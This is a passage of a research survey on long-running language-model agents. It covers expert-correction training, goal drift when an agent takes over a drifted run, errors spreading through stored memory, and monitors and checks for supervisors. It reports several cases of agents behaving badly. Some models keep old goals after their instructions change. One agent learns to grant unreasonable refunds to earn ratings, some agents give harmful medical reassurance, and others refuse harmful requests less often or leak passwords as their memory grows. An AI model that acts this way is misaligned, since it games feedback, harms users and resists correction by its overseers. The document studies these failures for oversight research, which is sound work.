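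DAgger is the standard remedy, but it is awkward to use with language models. Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* explains that DAgger collects single corrected actions, whereas software tests can check only a finished repair. Consulting the expert at every turn also takes a lot of compute, because the expert has to reprocess the history each time.

On-policy expert corrections adapt the idea:

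1. The student model starts a task.
2. At a random turn, a stronger model takes over, inherits the student's history and finishes the task.
3. The team discards runs that fail the software tests and runs with long repetitive stretches.
4. The student trains only on the expert's turns, with the earlier turns as input.

The training data therefore shows how an expert continues from the student's own mistakes. Unlike DAgger, the method has no guarantee of good performance, because the student controls only the first part of each run.

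The main student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already trained on 2,000 runs from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
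| Corrected and full runs, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Corrected and full runs, without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |

Training on fewer runs gave a better result when half of them began with the student's own work. Also training on the student's turns removed almost all of this gain, even though every run ended in a successful repair. The repetition filter removed under 4% of the runs, but leaving them in lowered the result by 3.6 points. Training on a run that passes all the tests can therefore still make the agent repeat itself.

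The gain did not come mainly from fewer loops. Among failed runs in which the student submitted no repair, GPT-5 judged the student to be stuck in a loop in 58.0% before the further training and 53.7% after training on the best mixture. Training on full expert runs alone lowered this to 50.0%.

*DeLoop* targets loops more directly and needs no expert. It finds each repeated call in the agent's own runs, pairs it with the first different action that broke the loop, and trains the model to prefer that action. With summarised histories, this cut the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For Qwen3-32B, loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The smaller model's loops probably resulted from being unable to solve the task more often than they caused it to fail.

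## Oversight of agents that carry memory

If an agent responds only to the present, a tester can usually find out how it behaves in a situation by putting it there and watching. An agent that reads its own transcript, or keeps notes between tasks, may pass the same test after one history and fail it after another.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to send an email, and each of 10 earlier events, such as a failed tool call or a user complaint, may or may not have happened. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. With 30 such events there are about 1.07 billion, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years.

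The number of tests needed depends on how many of these events affect the agent. Suppose each event happens half the time, and the agent fails only when three particular events have all happened. One random history in eight meets that condition, so 35 random tests have a 99% chance of including at least one. If the failure requires a particular outcome for each of ten events, the tester needs about 4,700 tests for the same chance. If the agent responds only to how many of the 30 events happened, 31 tests cover every case, but the tester must first know that the agent responds only to the count. Zhang and An's robot, for example, had to count repetitions but turned out to be tracking time.

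If an agent passes 300 random tests in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time on histories drawn in the same way. In use, however, the agent's own actions and mistakes shape its histories, which may also be much longer than any in the test.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested language models that manage a portfolio for a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, tells the model to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions. Emails from stakeholders push it towards low-emission stocks, and if the model gives in, later messages praise the change. The team measured how far each model had drifted from its goal:

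drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) / total budget.

A model with three quarters of its money in suitable stocks and the rest in unsuitable ones has a drift of 0.25.

GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, while seven newer models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) showed zero or near-zero drift. The team then had each newer model pick up a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and continue it for 10 steps, with the same goal and similar pressure.

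Two further tests concerned instructions. In the first, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the team changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions without announcing the change. The second measured how models rank conflicting instructions. The team put a request for profit in the system prompt and a request for low emissions in a user message directly after it.

| Model | After taking over the drifting run | After its own goal changed | With a conflicting user message |
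|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the goal | Switched | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | Switched | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Usually named the right goal, pursued it poorly | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Usually named the right goal, pursued it poorly | Switched | Better than without reasoning |
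| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Inconsistent | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal | Third best |

In one of its own runs, Qwen3-235B noted the growing criticism but still followed the profit forecasts. In a run it took over, it wrote that a renewable-energy holding reinforced the fund's commitment to sustainability.

The last column predicts the other two poorly. Qwen3-235B ranked the system prompt above the user more often than most models, yet it continued the drift and missed the change of goal. The Gemini models mostly followed the user but switched goals without trouble. A short test with conflicting instructions therefore cannot replace a test with a long history.

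Longer records seemed to do more harm. In another version, the agent had to minimise emissions until it reached a target and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten more steps before a newer model took over. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps when the first phase lasted 16 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did when it lasted 32. Most of the other models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the old ones.

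A model that takes over inherits a portfolio as well as a transcript, which is a weakness in the design. If it leaves the old stocks unsold, it scores as drifting even if the transcript had no effect on it. The prompt in the main tests explicitly told models to reallocate existing holdings. With a vaguer prompt, GPT-5-mini drifted too. Handing over the same portfolio with a transcript that shows no drift would better separate the portfolio's effect from the transcript's. The first takeover test also used only one drifting transcript, and a different transcript might change the ranking.

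The second setting was a hospital emergency department. The system prompt told the model to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition, and the pressure came from patient deaths, complaints and news reports. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than trading, but they also list differences in run length and the models' own values as possible explanations.

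In this setting, a model with no drift leaves a dying uninsured patient waiting behind an insured one with a minor complaint, so low drift is not the same as good conduct. The paper also notes that an agent that never drifts may be harder to correct. In the trading tests, two of the seven models continued with the old goal after their instructions were rewritten, so supervisors may not be able to redirect a running agent this way.

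### Errors that return through stored experience

Some agents also carry memory from one task to the next. The harness saves records of finished tasks and adds the most similar ones to the prompt when a new task arrives. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following.

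Memory helps an agent if the stored output was right. Researchers ran three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, under different rules for what to store. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one predicted a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network.

| What the agent stores | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, only the initial correct examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
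| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

To isolate the effect of stored errors, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same driving records but replaced the agent's stored paths with the true ones. The agent immediately did better than it had with its own paths, and under the two looser storage rules the gap grew during the run. Only the stored paths differed, so this is good causal evidence that errors spread through memory. However, the agent works on nuScenes recordings and chooses records partly by the car's own motion, so its scores share the weaknesses of other open-loop tests.

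Deleting records that had led to poor results raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the results were judged against known answers. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

An error can also return after someone deletes it. Suppose a household agent stores the rule "search every drawer before looking on the worktop". It follows the rule for a week, and the harness stores a record of each run. A supervisor then deletes the rule. When the agent next looks for lessons in its successful runs, it sees that they all began with the drawers and writes the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

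They compared memory designs on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of simulated science tasks, using three language models. Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and they tested the agent on other tasks with its memory frozen.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries drawn from those runs | 49.0% |
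| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory in the paper's table beat no memory on average, but stored rules were the weak part. The team also compared a version of its own design that discarded its guidance with one that stored it. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, the version that discarded guidance scored 54.7% and the one that stored it scored 26.7%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap on ALFWorld was much smaller, 96.0% against 92.7%.

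These results support discarding rules, but they are only indirect evidence that errors return. No experiment deletes a faulty rule and checks whether the agent writes it again. The team did trace each rule's ancestors, meaning the rules that were in the prompt during the runs it came from. In most of the six settings, a rule was more likely to be associated with low success if one of its ancestors was. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents fail at them more often and certain rules tend to appear with them, and Wang and colleagues present it only as an association.

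The study's most direct test of bad rules showed a small effect. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 23% without any rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task.

### Shortcuts learned from past success

Stored experience can also teach an agent a spurious proxy during use, without further training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its actions and customers' ratings. Its behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. A tester who stopped at round 50 would have missed the change.

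The team also wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent that had succeeded by reassuring patients advised someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and never without the memory. The team designed these histories to elicit the shortcut, so the figure does not estimate how often agents take such shortcuts in real use.

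Ordinary experience also made an agent refuse less often. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without notes, and 54.4% when it had notes on strategies it had used to fix software bugs. The comparison lacks a control with neutral notes of the same length, so longer input may account for part of the drop. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%.

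### Checks for testers and supervisors

In the table below, "tested" means that a check has exposed a problem in an experiment. An agent that passes the check may still be unsafe.

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Vary the history and keep the present situation fixed | Tested on driving policies and language-model agents |
| Start the agent from a long record that contains mistakes or drift | Tested in simulated trading and triage |
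| Run the same cases with and without memory | Tested on several kinds of language-model agent |
| Repeat the same cases as the memory grows | Tested on office and coding assistants |
| Log what the agent writes to memory and what it retrieves | Partly tested: logs helped to predict some failures |
| Change the goal partway through a run | Tested in simulated trading |
| After deleting an entry, look for later entries that repeat it | Inference from error reproduction |
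| Compare summaries with the records they replace | Inference from errors found in summaries |

The matched-history test in ALFWorld is a good model for the first check because its neutral turns separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, combined several of these checks. They began with an email assistant that worked through a mailbox from the energy company Enron in the period before its collapse. Unsafe replies accumulated over time, but this also happened with an assistant that had no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. If they had only counted failures over time, they would have mistaken the effect of the changing emails for an effect of memory.

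Their controlled method works as follows:

1. Build the memory from the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on, and save a copy each time.
2. Put the same 40 requests to the agent with each copy, without letting it store anything new.
3. Put the same requests to the agent without memory.
4. Blame the memory only if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without it is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.

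The last condition matters because two replies can differ by chance. On simulated medical and university records, the share of unsafe replies due to memory rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that retrieve widely from the past, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that keeps only recent interactions. The team had chosen requests likely to cause trouble. Rates were lower on ordinary requests but also rose as the memory grew. The rise mostly persisted when the team shuffled the stored interactions, so the memory's contents mattered more than their order.

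They also gave coding assistants a fixed note about a routine task, surrounded by up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless records. In all seven combinations of model and platform, including those with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the assistants exposed passwords or keys more often as the records grew. Testing an agent with an empty memory would therefore underestimate this risk.

A supervisor can use logs of what an agent retrieves to step in before it replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that reads the request and the retrieved entries. It caught 97% of the unsafe replies in the medical setting and 98% in the university one. Its combined scores for accuracy and coverage imply that roughly half of its alarms were false, so someone would have to review many harmless cases.

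Testers can also use logs to correct their judgements. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an answer that two language-model judges scored at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never opened the record the answer depended on. This is a single case, but checking the log takes little effort. A log shows only that an entry was in the prompt, so to find out whether the agent used it, the tester has to remove or change the entry and run the case again.

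### Summaries, raw records and latent memory

A supervisor can read and correct a written summary far more easily than a transcript of thousands of steps, but summaries can introduce errors. In one of the Enron examples, two employees were due severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000. The assistant combined these in its memory into a range for all European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, which neither original email supports.

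Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared eight memory designs and found that those that retrieved summaries tended to produce more unsafe replies than those that retrieved exact text. Some of the summary-based designs also retrieved more widely, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of summarising. *More Memory, Worse Agents* reports results in the same direction, but it measures task success rather than safety.

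Raw records avoid the errors that summarizing can introduce, but they preserve every mistake as an example the agent may copy, and few people will read them in full. One reasonable arrangement is to keep the raw record for auditors and have the agent work from guidance written for the current task. The supervisor can read that guidance, and it does not accumulate from one task to the next. Nobody has tested whether this makes oversight more effective.

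Latent memory, such as the short numerical code in Dashora and colleagues' robots, is the hardest kind to supervise because a person cannot read or edit it. Testers have to rely on experiments, such as swapping one history for another or checking how well earlier actions predict later ones. Probes can also help if testers check them on rollouts, where their accuracy may be much lower than on demonstrations.

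### What a reset removes

Clearing the memory removes bad examples, old goals and faulty rules, but it also removes whatever the agent has learned. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a reset would lower the success rate from 53.5% with records of past runs to 40.6% without memory. A reset does less harm when the memory is poor. ExpeL, an older method that stores general rules, succeeded in only 7.2% of ALFWorld tasks with Llama-4-Scout, compared with 29.3% for the same model without memory.

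A reset can also delete instructions that should still apply. If a user tells an agent not to contact a client before Friday and the agent restarts on Wednesday, it no longer has that instruction. Operators can keep such instructions in a separate file that survives resets, but someone has to recognise them as standing instructions when they arrive. A reset also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A trading agent that restarts after drifting still holds the wrong stocks, and without the transcript it has no record of why it bought them.

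For an agent that has been running for a long time, restoring an earlier copy of the memory is less drastic than erasing it. The copies that Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved for testing could also be used this way. In the refund example, a supervisor could return to the copy from round 50 and lose ten rounds of experience instead of sixty. This use of the copies is an inference, and its benefit depends on someone noticing the change soon after it happens.

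### Proposals for governing memory

Several papers from 2026 propose rules for what agents may remember. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence". They say each entry should have a type, a source, an expiry date and limits on who can use it. Their paper is a perspective piece without experiments, and the evidence above raises a problem with each of the three properties. Minimal memory makes agents less competent. Written rules are the easiest entries to review, but storing them lowered success in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Deleting an entry does not undo the actions it has already influenced.

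*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking every entry before storing it and letting unused entries fade. How well this works depends on what performs the check. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, a language-model judge more than doubled accuracy on medical records compared with storing everything, but the driving agent did worse with the judge than with its starting memory of 180 correct examples.

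Fading has a more specific problem. An entry's weight after t days without use is

weight = exp(−(t/η)^κ),

where η sets how fast entries fade and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η = 30 and κ = 1, an entry that the agent used yesterday has a weight of 0.97, and one it last used 90 days ago has a weight of 0.05. A bad habit that the agent follows every day never fades, while a warning about a rare emergency soon does. Standing instructions and safety rules would need an exemption, which again means that someone has to identify them.

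*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works and finds much more research on storing and retrieving memories than on correcting or removing them. The ability to roll an agent back to an earlier state is the rarest of all. The paper proposes five properties that a memory system should preserve. One is that deleting an entry also deletes what the agent derived from it. The paper also outlines a pilot test that scores how well a system updates and recovers its memory.

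Deleting everything derived from an entry would address error reproduction, but it is hard to do precisely. If each new rule draws on five runs, and each run had five rules in its prompt, a rule has up to 25 parents and 625 grandparents. In a store of a few hundred rules, deleting every descendant of one bad rule could soon remove almost everything. To delete more selectively, a supervisor would need to know which rules in the prompt influenced the agent, and a prompt log only records which rules were present.

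*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists verification after deletion among the field's open gaps. It also describes a measure that compares how well an agent does later tasks with its original memory and with an edited copy. A supervisor could use this comparison to check whether a deleted rule still affects the agent's behaviour.

The risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) already includes one of the checks in the table above. It compares how often models give unsafe responses with and without a memory of interactions that earned good feedback. The memories were built for the test, so the results don't show how the same models would behave after months of use.
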